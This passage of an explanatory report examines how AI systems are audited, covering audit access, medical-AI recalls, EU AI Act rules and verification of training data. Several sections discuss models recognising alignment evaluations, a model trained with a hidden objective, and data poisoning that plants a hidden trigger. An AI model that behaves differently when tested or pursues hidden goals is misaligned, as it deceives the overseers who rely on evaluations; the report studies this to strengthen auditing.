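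Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a rival that learned how to speed up its research could add to the risk METR was assessing. But Anthropic would also have a commercial interest in the same redactions, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered. They have to trust METR, and METR itself regretted this. As a partial remedy, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

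### The White House accord

METR could do this work because Anthropic agreed to it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, is meant to bring outside auditors into more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it in September 2026. It set out four commitments but no dates, which the White House added on 3 December after a meeting with the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has to do:

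- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

The commitments are voluntary. The list attaches no penalty to a missed date, and nothing determines when the auditors must finish.

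The list also does not specify what the auditors should examine. The internal team is to monitor model safety, but the only commitment about the auditor is to hire one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge as a promise to partner with outside auditors or evaluators, which could mean anything from three weeks of black-box tests to the access that METR had.

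Auditors also need criteria, and the minimum standards are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Each company will presumably write its own, since the standards are internal, so two companies could pass audits against very different requirements. The accord may still be useful as a first step, because a company that has hired an auditor will find it more awkward to refuse that auditor information. But a company could keep this promise by signing a contract for a very shallow audit.

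### The developers' view

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, described its members' approach in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a year before the accord. The Forum accepts that outside assessment can build confidence in safety claims, but only "where appropriate" and as a complement to internal work. It argues that internal teams know their systems best and that outsiders bring independent methods and specialist knowledge.

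The Forum distinguishes three purposes for outside assessments. In confirmation, assessors check the developer's own work by repeating its tests or examining its reasoning. They might ask whether a test of biological knowledge measures the ability to make a weapon or only familiarity with microbiology. In robustness assessments, outsiders choose their own methods, which can include trying to break through the safeguards. In supplementation, they design tests or provide extra staff for work the developer cannot do alone.

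These assessments differ in how much independent assurance they give. An outside biologist who designs a test under the developer's direction is doing first-party work in the ISO/IEC sense, even if the test is useful. Robustness assessments come closest to what Brundage and colleagues want, because the assessors decide how to investigate.

The two sides agree that outside auditors cannot replace a company's own safety staff. They differ over who decides when an audit is needed and how deep it goes. The Forum would let developers choose the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. Developers know when a model is ready for meaningful tests, but they also want to meet their launch dates. Auditors who come only when invited can't act as a check on a developer's decision to skip an audit.

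### Cost, secrecy, scarce auditors and voluntary access

Cost is a serious objection for small companies. A company with $10 million in annual revenue would spend 3 to 6% of it on a level 1 audit, and would have to pay again when the finding lapsed. Brundage and colleagues direct their proposal at frontier developers, whose models many other companies build on, so one audit can benefit many products. The harder problem is that a developer that pays for thorough audits may lose ground to competitors that don't. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence. They also discuss a general legal requirement, which would cover developers that don't sell to governments.

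Developers also fear that auditors will leak their secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had targeted it. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

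Auditors can reduce this risk by working at the developer's premises or on monitored devices, and by letting only a few of their people see the most sensitive material, as buyers do when they examine a company before a merger. Some technical methods also let auditors run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets, but developers and auditors have tried these only on small systems not in commercial use. How much auditors need to see depends on the question they have to answer.

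The shortage of auditors is partly due to the number of people needed. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks to address one question at one company. Repeating it twice a year at all six companies in the accord would take about 330 person-weeks, or roughly seven full-time people. Covering every important risk would take many more. Both the Forum and Brundage and colleagues also say that few organisations have the necessary skills. Brundage and colleagues propose that large audit firms work with specialists, and that universities supply part-time auditors after extra training.

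More auditors will not help if they are afraid to take on the riskiest systems. A developer whose share price fell after a critical report could sue the small audit firm that wrote it. Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors who work in good faith and follow accepted practice, as long as victims can still hold someone liable.

The most fundamental weakness is that access is voluntary, so the company can end it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Anthropic did not, and it made no redactions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

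Voluntary access can produce critical findings, as METR's reviews of Anthropic did, but it is much less likely to expose a developer with something serious to hide, since that developer can decline. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors can. That works once an audit has begun, but only a legal duty or pressure from customers and insurers can make a reluctant company start one. Who pays the auditors also affects how freely they can criticise.

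Even unlimited access would not let auditors answer every question. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, supports a role for outside evaluators but worries that the science of auditing is less developed than discussion of it suggests. Developers do not make structured claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment test only because its training taught it to do well on such tests.

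This objection has less force for checks that auditors can already make, such as whether a company followed its own release procedure, whether the tested model is the one on sale, and whether a public report matches the private version. It has more force for certifying that a model would not seek control, because nobody yet knows how to do that, and repeating an unreliable test every month would not make it more reliable.

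## Whether tests before release predict behaviour in use

Auditors who return every few months can correct a misleading test result, but a certifier that tests a system once, before release, has to assume that the system and the test conditions resemble what the public will encounter. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) doubt this assumption in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, arguing that many of the most consequential behaviours of AI systems emerge only after release, when the systems encounter new data and users start adapting to them.

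Tests before release can fail to predict behaviour in use for three reasons. The setting may change, for example if the ranking company tests its software on applications for office jobs and then sells it to hospitals. The system may change, because the company retrains it every month. Or the software may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, or its maker may treat the two differently. Testing in more settings helps with the first problem, and testing again after each update helps with the second. Neither helps much if the software can detect a test.

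### Recalls of medical AI

Most of the evidence about settings comes from medicine, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes lists of authorised AI devices and of recalls. Nearly all these devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but doesn't have to run a trial on patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) warns that a device with little evidence behind it can serve as the comparison for the next one.

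*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI-enabled medical devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%) in a total of 182 recalls, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

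First recalls were most common in the first year after clearance, even after adjusting for the many newer devices that had not been in use long enough to have later recalls. About 3.4% of devices had a first recall within a year, another 3.1% over the next two years and 1.7% over the two years after that. So serious faults that appear in ordinary use often appear quickly, and a longer or more realistic trial might have caught some of them.

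It is less clear how far testing on patients reduces recalls. Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after allowing for manufacturer type, clearance year and medical specialty. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43 by August 2024, after a median of 458 days. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study, 7.2% where the information was missing and 2.6% for devices with a study. When Ren and colleagues allowed for about 30 other features, the recall rate for devices with missing information was only 1.39 times that for devices with a study (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 3.52), which is compatible with no effect.

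The two analyses probably disagree less than they seem to. Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problems that users or manufacturers had already reported. If skipping a clinical study leads to faults, and the faults lead first to reports and then to a recall, this adjustment hides part of the effect. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether a device includes hardware, even though the recall rate was 12.1% for devices that combine software and hardware and 2.1% for software alone. Clinical validation probably helps, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

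Reports of clinical studies can also lack detail. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, looked at the same 903 devices and found reported clinical studies for 13 of the 43 recalled ones. Only four of these 13 had details of the study's design, and only one had separate results for men and women.

Recalls are a poor measure of how well a system works, because they happen only when somebody notices a fault and the manufacturer acts on it. If the manufacturer fixes the fault with an ordinary software update and doesn't call it a recall, the fault doesn't appear in the figures. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices that Lee and colleagues studied but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too fast. Another possibility is that their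 devices are in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault.

A recall may also have little to do with the algorithm. Among the recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, the most often reported problems were with how people used the device (12 devices), followed by the software's operation (11) and its output (10). A recall strongly suggests that a problem went undetected before release, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that a device works.

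### The same measure before and after release

A better way to judge a test is to measure the same thing again in use. Epic Systems supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals and offers them models that predict what will happen to patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 studies in which other researchers checked these models on more than 2.3 million patients.

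The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to one who doesn't. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The table compares Epic's figures with the average from outside studies.

| What the model predicts | Epic's figure | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
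| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's own tests predicted performance almost exactly for one model and badly for others, so a buyer can't simply lower a developer's results by a standard amount. Part of the gap for the end-of-life model comes from the choice of patients. Two of the three outside studies covered only people with cancer, and the third, on older adults in general, found 0.82.

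The gap for Epic's sepsis tool, which missed two thirds of cases, is harder to dismiss. The tool scored below Epic's range at all eleven sites in the pooled studies, and its lowest score, 0.54, was barely better than chance. One likely reason for the gap is that the tool used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the tool could do well in a test by flagging cases that doctors already knew about.

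Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it prospectively on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, and Wong and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92. The new version did better than the old one at every site.

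By this measure, Epic's test was a good guide, but it left out much of what a hospital needs to know. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37. At such thresholds, only 13 to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis, and staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours. A hospital that copied its threshold from another could miss many patients with sepsis or give its nurses too many false alarms to handle.

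Field results have weaknesses too. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis by the cultures and antibiotics that doctors ordered. An alert may prompt a doctor to order these, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. The researchers found no rise in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely. They also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because the model gives no reliable score for them. At one site this excluded 30% of sepsis cases.

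Good field evidence also doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

### When an update makes a new system

All four health systems had tuned the sepsis model, so Wong and colleagues could not tell how it performs without tuning. A tuned or updated model is not quite the one the developer tested, so a law that relies on tests before release has to specify how much a model can change before its test results no longer apply.

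The EU requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but the AI Act is not entirely consistent about what counts as one. The definition in Article 3(23) covers unplanned changes by which compliance "is affected". Recital 128, which helps to interpret the articles, refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system as an example. A provider that doesn't know whether an update has made its software less accurate would have to reassess it under the recital's wording, but perhaps not under the article's.

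Two provisions treat changes planned in advance more leniently. According to the text from Osborne Clarke, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation, but only for systems that "continue to learn" after release. The general definition excludes planned changes to any system. The ranking company retrains its software once a month, but the software doesn't learn while employers use it. The company can probably rely on the definition, but it has a weaker claim to the explicit exemption in Article 43(4).

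*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) works through examples of changes to AI systems. It was written for the think tank CERRE, whose series on the subject had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. In one example, a retailer buys software to rank outside applicants, then feeds it attendance records to judge employees for promotion and adds a feature that analyses videos. This is likely to be a substantial modification, and the retailer would take on the provider's duties. The outcome is less clear if the retailer only changes the weights in the vendor's settings, or if the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one.

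Under the Commission's general guide to product law, what matters is whether a change takes the product outside the original risk assessment by creating a new hazard or raising the level of risk. Manufacturers don't have to repeat tests on aspects the change doesn't affect, so a new assessment may cost less than the first. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines specifically for AI.

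Even perfect guidelines for single systems would miss some failures. Schnurr describes a hospital in which one system estimates each patient's surgical risk, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm after the operation. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer patients, as planned, and it becomes more accurate. But a given risk score now means something different, so the alarm system may respond too late, even though nobody has changed it. Neither provider has made a substantial modification. Someone would have to test the two systems together, and the hospital may be the only party able to do that.

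The FDA handles planned updates through predetermined change control plans. Congress wrote these into law in December 2022, and the agency explained how they apply to AI in guidance issued in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and how it will collect data, retrain and test each new version, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

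Under such a plan, the original test results still apply only to the original version, but each later version has to pass tests that the FDA has reviewed in advance. Under the EU's internal control, a provider could write an equally good plan, but nobody outside the company has to read it before release. In both systems, though, a manufacturer can plan tests only for the problems it foresees.

### Whether an updated system is still the same

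The philosopher Andrea Ferrario thinks that these difficulties have a common root. In Ferrario (2026), *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, he argues that regulators who reassess "new" systems need an account of what makes a system the same. He adapts a theory about human-made objects. On this theory, an AI system remains the same over time if three things stay constant:

- its function
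- the set of requirements that define proper working, such as accuracy and fairness
- the level at which it meets them

The AI Act's rules on intended purpose and on high-risk systems correspond to the function and the requirements, but the Act doesn't define a measured level. Ferrario gives the example of a system that sorts emergency patients by priority. During an outbreak of a respiratory disease, its provider retrains it every night for a month and adds new fairness constraints. Its accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment. The Act provides a concept relevant to this dispute, but no figure that would settle it.

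Ferrario finds a wider gap where two systems exist at the same time. Suppose a vendor sells the ranking software under two names, with different screens, and an authority finds that one version discriminates. The Act has no test for deciding whether the finding applies to the other. Some product laws do. A medical device manufacturer, for instance, can use clinical data from an equivalent device if it proves that the two are technically, biologically and clinically similar. But no product law covers hiring software. Even with a legal test, an authority would need to prove which model each customer receives.

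As a remedy, Ferrario proposes combining accuracy, safety, fairness and other measures into one overall level with a few steps. Small fluctuations would not prompt a new assessment, but a fall to a lower step would. This would make the threshold visible, and providers would have to declare and justify how they weight each measure. However, a gain in one measure can cancel out a loss in another. The June update of the ranking software might have improved overall accuracy and harmed one group without changing the combined level. A separate minimum for each requirement would be safer but would require more frequent reassessments.

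### When the product recognises the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-documented example of a product that behaved well only in tests. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported that, on the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Both models had passed the official laboratory test.

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in Volkswagen cars used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to detect when a laboratory was testing the car. The software ran the emission controls fully during tests but cut them back on the road, where emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit. Volkswagen admitted this and said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software, many of them in Europe, where they had passed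 type approval.

The laboratory test would have given good results however often it was repeated. The researchers found the discrepancy because they measured the same gases in conditions that the car could not distinguish from ordinary driving.

The EU kept its approval before sale and added checks of this kind. It had begun work on road tests before the scandal, and from September 2017 new models had to pass a road test with portable measuring equipment. At first, their emissions in this test could be up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit. Since September 2020, national authorities have also had to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered in their country the previous year. The Commission can test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

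People at Volkswagen wrote the software that detected the test, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it. Test scenarios often have features that real tasks lack, such as a password left in plain view. This matters most for alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation.

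A model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would, so this figure is not evidence of cheating. But such frequent suspicion makes it hard to find out whether suspicion changes the model's behaviour. Testers could compare the cases in which the model suspected a test with those in which it didn't, but only about 40 in 1,000 would be free of suspicion. If the model misbehaved in 2% of those 40, a tester would expect to see less than one instance. The 40 cases may also differ from the rest in other ways, for example by being simpler.

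It would help to know how often the same model suspects a test during ordinary work. A good result in an alignment evaluation is much weaker evidence of how the model will behave with customers if it rarely has that suspicion in ordinary work. If it suspects a test nearly as often there as in evaluations, suspicion can't explain much of any difference in its behaviour between the two. Testers could make their scenarios more realistic, or they could examine samples of real use with the users' permission, which would be the closest equivalent to measuring a car on the road.

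### A comparison that would settle more

Tests before release can show that one version of a system reached a given result under stated conditions, and they can stop a system with an obvious fault before it hurts anyone. A failure is usually more informative than a pass, since a system that fails a controlled test will seldom do better in a busy hospital. Tests also provide a baseline for later comparison. Without Epic's figures, Patel and colleagues could not have found that the sepsis model fell short of them.

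Nobody yet knows how often systems that pass tests before release perform as expected in use, or whether a certifier's tests predict performance better than a provider's. Recall studies concentrate on known failures, and the outside studies of Epic's models cover one company's products at sites that researchers happened to study. A more useful study would take a random sample of authorised systems, including those that have drawn no complaints. Before release, each provider or certifier would state the result it expects in use and a range around it. Six months later, independent researchers would measure the same thing at sites the provider had not chosen, and count how often the result fell inside the range.

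The measure would have to be agreed beforehand. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its developer used the same data to argue that the tool was fair by a different measure, based on whether a given risk score means the same thing for every group.

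Researchers would also need enough data. Vadlamani and colleagues want auditors to treat compliance as a statistical estimate with a margin of error, and that margin is wide for the ranking software. Suppose employers shortlist about 20% of applicants, and the rule allows a gap of two percentage points between men and women. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, chance alone can easily shift the measured gap by up to 3.5 points either way, so the result could not show whether the software complies. To measure the gap to within one point, they would need about 12,000 applicants of each sex. Few employers receive that many for comparable jobs, so many employers would have to share their records.

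## What documentation and training data auditors need

By comparing 12,000 men with 12,000 women, an auditor could measure how far apart the ranking software places them, but not find out why. The cause might be a gap in the training data, a badly chosen target or an untested update. To find it, the auditor needs documents and data that only the provider has. With the same material, the auditor can find some faults before the software ranks any applicants.

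### What the technical documentation contains

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must draw up technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. The table follows the amended text from Osborne Clarke.

| Part of the file | What an auditor can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| General description: purpose, version, hardware, connected software, instructions for deployers | Which system and which use the provider's claims cover | Whether customers run that version, and for that purpose |
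| Design: methods, pre-trained components, key choices and trade-offs, what the system optimises for | Whether the design suits the purpose | Whether the engineers built what they described |
| Data: origin, scope, selection, labelling, cleaning | Whether the provider thought about likely gaps and errors | Whether the description is accurate |
| Tests: test data, measures, possible discrimination, signed and dated logs and reports | What the provider tested, when, and who answers for it | Whether it left out bad results, and how the system does on other data |
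| Limits and safeguards: accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable harms, human oversight, cybersecurity | Which weaknesses the provider admits | Weaknesses it doesn't know about |
| Reasons for the choice of performance measures | Whether the provider measured something relevant | Whether another measure would look worse |
| Risk management system | Which risks the provider considered | Whether its precautions work |
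| Changes, both past and planned | Which updates the provider thought relevant | The effect of updates it thought irrelevant |
| Standards applied, or the solutions used instead | Which criteria to audit against | Whether the system meets them |
| Declaration of conformity | Who takes responsibility | How the system behaves |
| Plan for monitoring after release | Whether the provider could notice a fault like the one in June | Whether anyone carries out the plan |

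The most useful item may be a description of what the system optimises for. If the ranking company trained its software to predict which applicants recruiters shortlisted in the past, the software will tend to repeat those recruiters' preferences, including unfair ones. If it trained the software to predict who did well in the job, it had no performance data on applicants whom employers rejected. An auditor can spot either problem without running a test, and then design tests to measure its effect.

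Auditors can also compare parts of the file with each other. Suppose the monitoring plan calls for a monthly comparison of shortlisting rates for men and women, but the data description shows that the company never records an applicant's sex. At least one of the two must be wrong. A consistent file can still be inaccurate, and Annex IV requires a description of the data sets, not the data themselves. An auditor has to look at the records to check the description.

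The simplified form for smaller companies covers the same elements. The original Act offered it to small and medium-sized companies, and the 2026 amendments extended it to small mid-caps, the next size up. Any company that wants to simplify its documentation must use the form, but Article 11 sets no deadline for the Commission to design it.

How much information auditors lose will depend on what providers must enter on the form. One line on discrimination testing may be enough if it gives the measure, the sample size and the result for each group, but auditors would learn almost nothing from a yes to whether the provider tested for discrimination. The simplification doesn't reduce anyone's right to see the data, so an authority investigating a small company may need the data sooner.

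### Legal access to data, models and source code

Notified bodies have the most detailed access rights. These cover biometric systems and, as Jacobs and colleagues point out, AI in regulated products as well. The amended Act keeps the original order:

1. The body examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, and as far as its tasks require, it gets full access to the training data, the validation data (which developers use to tune a system) and the test data. The provider can grant this access remotely.
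2. The body can demand more evidence or further tests, and runs its own if the provider's don't satisfy it.
3. The body can get access to the model, including its relevant parameters, only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. It has to give reasons, and the law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies.

Legislators evidently considered the model more sensitive than the data. This makes sense for a provider, because anyone who copies the parameters has much of the product. But the data may well be more sensitive for the people whose records are in it.

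Hiring software goes through internal control, so no notified body sees its data. The market surveillance authority is the first outsider with a right to see it, and can demand full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data, as far as its tasks require. To see source code, the authority must make a reasoned request. The code must also be necessary to assess compliance, and checks based on the data and documentation must have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

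The provision on authorities' access doesn't mention parameters. General product law allows authorities to take product samples and reverse-engineer them, but it is unclear what would count as a sample if the model runs only on the provider's servers.

Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, have weaker powers. If an equality body suspects that the ranking software discriminates, it asks the market surveillance authority for the documentation, which the authority must obtain from the provider if necessary. If the documentation isn't enough to establish whether the software discriminates, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test. The 2026 amendments made the authority the intermediary, which spares providers duplicate requests but makes equality bodies dependent on how quickly the authority acts.

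Some of the information may belong to a different company. If the ranking software runs on a general-purpose model from a large developer, the ranking company probably cannot see that model's training data. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the ranking company needs to comply. An authority that cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model can ask the Commission's AI Office for it, and the Office must supply what the Office considers relevant within 30 days.

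The Commission supervises the general-purpose models themselves. Their providers must document the type and origin of the training data, the number of data points, how they obtained and filtered the data, and how they checked for unsuitable sources and biases, and they must hand over this documentation on request. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk, meaning that its capabilities could cause harm on a very large scale. Every provider, exempt or not, must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

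The Commission can request any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that information is insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model directly. It can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that refuses risks a fine, with the same maximum as for a large company that breaches the high-risk rules.

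These powers have applied since August 2026, but they don't include an explicit right to the full training data. To see particular data, the Commission would presumably have to argue that it needs the data to assess compliance.

Everyone who obtains such material under the Act must keep it confidential. Authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, must protect it against theft, and must delete it once they no longer need it. If police or migration authorities developed a system themselves, its documentation stays on their premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see it.

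Deletion protects applicants, but it also prevents a second auditor from using the authority's copy to check the first one's work. The provider may not have the data either, because its duty to keep the documentation for ten years doesn't cover the data sets. With monthly retraining, the records used to train the June version of the ranking software might be gone by the following spring. The AI Office can order companies to preserve data for the systems it supervises directly. National authorities should ask for the same early in an investigation.

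### What training data reveals

Black-box tests show how a system treats the inputs that testers think of. Testers can find other inputs to try by examining the training data, and some faults are visible only in that data. Suppose the ranking company trained its software on 200,000 past applications.

Gaps in coverage are the easiest problems to find in training data. If only 300 of the applications came from nurses, the software had little data from which to learn what makes a good nurse, and an auditor who knows this can test it on nurses before a hospital buys it. The software might still do well on nurses, so the gap is only a reason to test. Good coverage doesn't prove that the software is fair, because a data set can represent past applicants perfectly and still record years of discrimination against some of them.

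Label errors are harder to detect from outside because they often affect the tests too. A label is the answer the software learns to predict, in this case whether an applicant was suitable. Suppose some employers recorded everyone who withdrew an application as unsuitable, and more women than men withdrew. The software would learn to rank women lower, and a test that used the same labels would count those rankings as correct. An auditor could pick 250 men and 250 women at random and check their labels against the original files. If 10 of the men's labels and 30 of the women's were wrong, that would explain at least part of the gap.

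Test results can also mislead if the test records were in the training data, because software tends to do better on records it has already seen. People often apply for several jobs, so the same CV can easily end up in both sets. If 30% of the test records overlap, and the software is right 95% of the time on those and 75% of the time on new ones, the measured accuracy will be 81%. An auditor needs both data sets to find the overlap, and reworded copies are much harder to spot than exact ones. Language models have a similar problem when a public benchmark's questions and answers appear on web pages that developers collect for training.

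Outputs rarely show whether the provider had a right to use its data. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to address where their data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. In the ranking company's records, an auditor might find profiles copied from a social network, or doctors' letters that applicants had enclosed to explain a gap in employment. A general-purpose model's training data might contain images of child abuse or instructions for making weapons. Output filters can hide such material from a tester even though the model has learned from it.

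Finally, somebody may have poisoned the data, which means tampering with it to plant a behaviour. An employee of the ranking company could add 50 invented applications that all mention the same obscure certificate, and label them all excellent. The software might then favour anyone who mentions the certificate. A tester would be unlikely to try the certificate, but an auditor with the data could search for rare phrases that always come with a good label. The Act requires measures against poisoning where appropriate, including the poisoning of pre-trained components, which would leave no trace in the ranking company's own records.

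### The auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment on this kind of access. The researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to give whatever answers reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, wrongly rate highly. Four teams that didn't know this had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could use the model's parameters and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not. Goyal and colleagues cite the experiment as a direct test of how access affects an audit.

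The game doesn't show how much the training data contributed. The successful teams had both the data and the parameters, and either alone might have been enough. Only one team worked without them, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky. To separate the effects, researchers would need some teams with only the data, some with only the parameters, some with both and some with neither.

The training data was also unusually revealing. Marks and colleagues had trained the model on invented documents describing the errors of reward models, so a team that found these documents had a strong hint. If a model picked up a bad objective by accident, its training data would probably contain no such documents.

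### Sampling training data in China

China tells providers of generative AI how much of their training data to check. Its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set out the method in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), and a national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, people examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96% must be free of 31 listed risks. These range from content that violates "socialist core values" to discrimination and breaches of commercial rights. Software, such as keyword filters and classifiers, examines at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. Before collecting data from a source, the provider must sample it, and must not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful.

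The AI Act contains no such numbers. It requires data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. This standard covers more kinds of fault but is harder to apply consistently than China's, under which assessors mainly have to agree on which items are bad. However, the provider can carry out the Chinese assessment itself, so the figures are no more independent than those produced under internal control.

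A random sample of 4,000 items measures common problems well. If 4% of the items are bad, the sample will usually put the rate between 3.4% and 4.6%, however large the data set. But it can easily miss rare problems. With 50 planted applications among the ranking company's 200,000, a sample of 4,000 would contain one on average, and there would be a 36% chance that it contained none. A reader who came across one would see an ordinary application with an unfamiliar certificate, and even if they recognised it as fake, the data set would still have a pass rate of almost 100%. A targeted search of all the data is much more promising than a random sample for finding planted behaviour.

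### Checking that the data shown is the data used

All of this assumes the provider shows auditors the data it really used. The ranking company could remove the doctors' letters and the invented applications before handing over a copy.

For a small model, the simplest check is to train it again. If the software was trained on 200,000 records with a conventional method, an auditor could probably retrain it in minutes or hours. With the same data, code and random settings, the result should match the software on sale exactly or very closely. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), which gives an early formal statement of the problem, treats complete retraining as the brute-force solution. Retraining a large model is too expensive, so a useful check must cost much less than the original training. In the paper's approach, the developer gives the verifier a training transcript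 containing the data, information about the training process and copies of the model saved along the way. With a good set of tests, a developer will very probably pass if it reported its data truthfully and very probably fail if it didn't.

A hash, a short code that a program computes from a file, partly solves this problem. If anyone changes a single record, the code almost certainly changes too. If the ranking company gives an outsider the hash of its data on the day of training, it can't later swap in a cleaned copy unnoticed. But the hash shows only that the data existed on that day. The company could give the outsider the hash of a clean data set and train on a different one.

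*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that links a model's data to its training. A model learns in many small steps, each of which processes a batch of data and adjusts the parameters. For every step, the system records fingerprints of the batch and of the model before and after. Each record depends on the one before it, so nobody can alter an old record without breaking the chain. The system reruns a random selection of steps to check that the stated data produces the stated change.

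The fingerprint captures only part of the information in the parameters so that it is fast enough to run at every step. Liu and Sharma proved that a change which leaves the fingerprint intact must affect many parameters, which makes the change easier to detect when the system repeats the step. On a language model with two billion parameters, their method increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. They tested it on models with 100 million to two billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have.

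Such checks can easily miss falsification confined to a few steps, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the system repeats each step with a probability of 1%. A developer that falsifies 500 steps has only a 0.7% chance of escaping detection (0.99 to the power of 500), but one that falsifies a single step has a 99% chance. The 50 planted applications might fit into one step, though the model might not learn much from seeing them once. Repeating more steps would make detection more likely but raise the cost.

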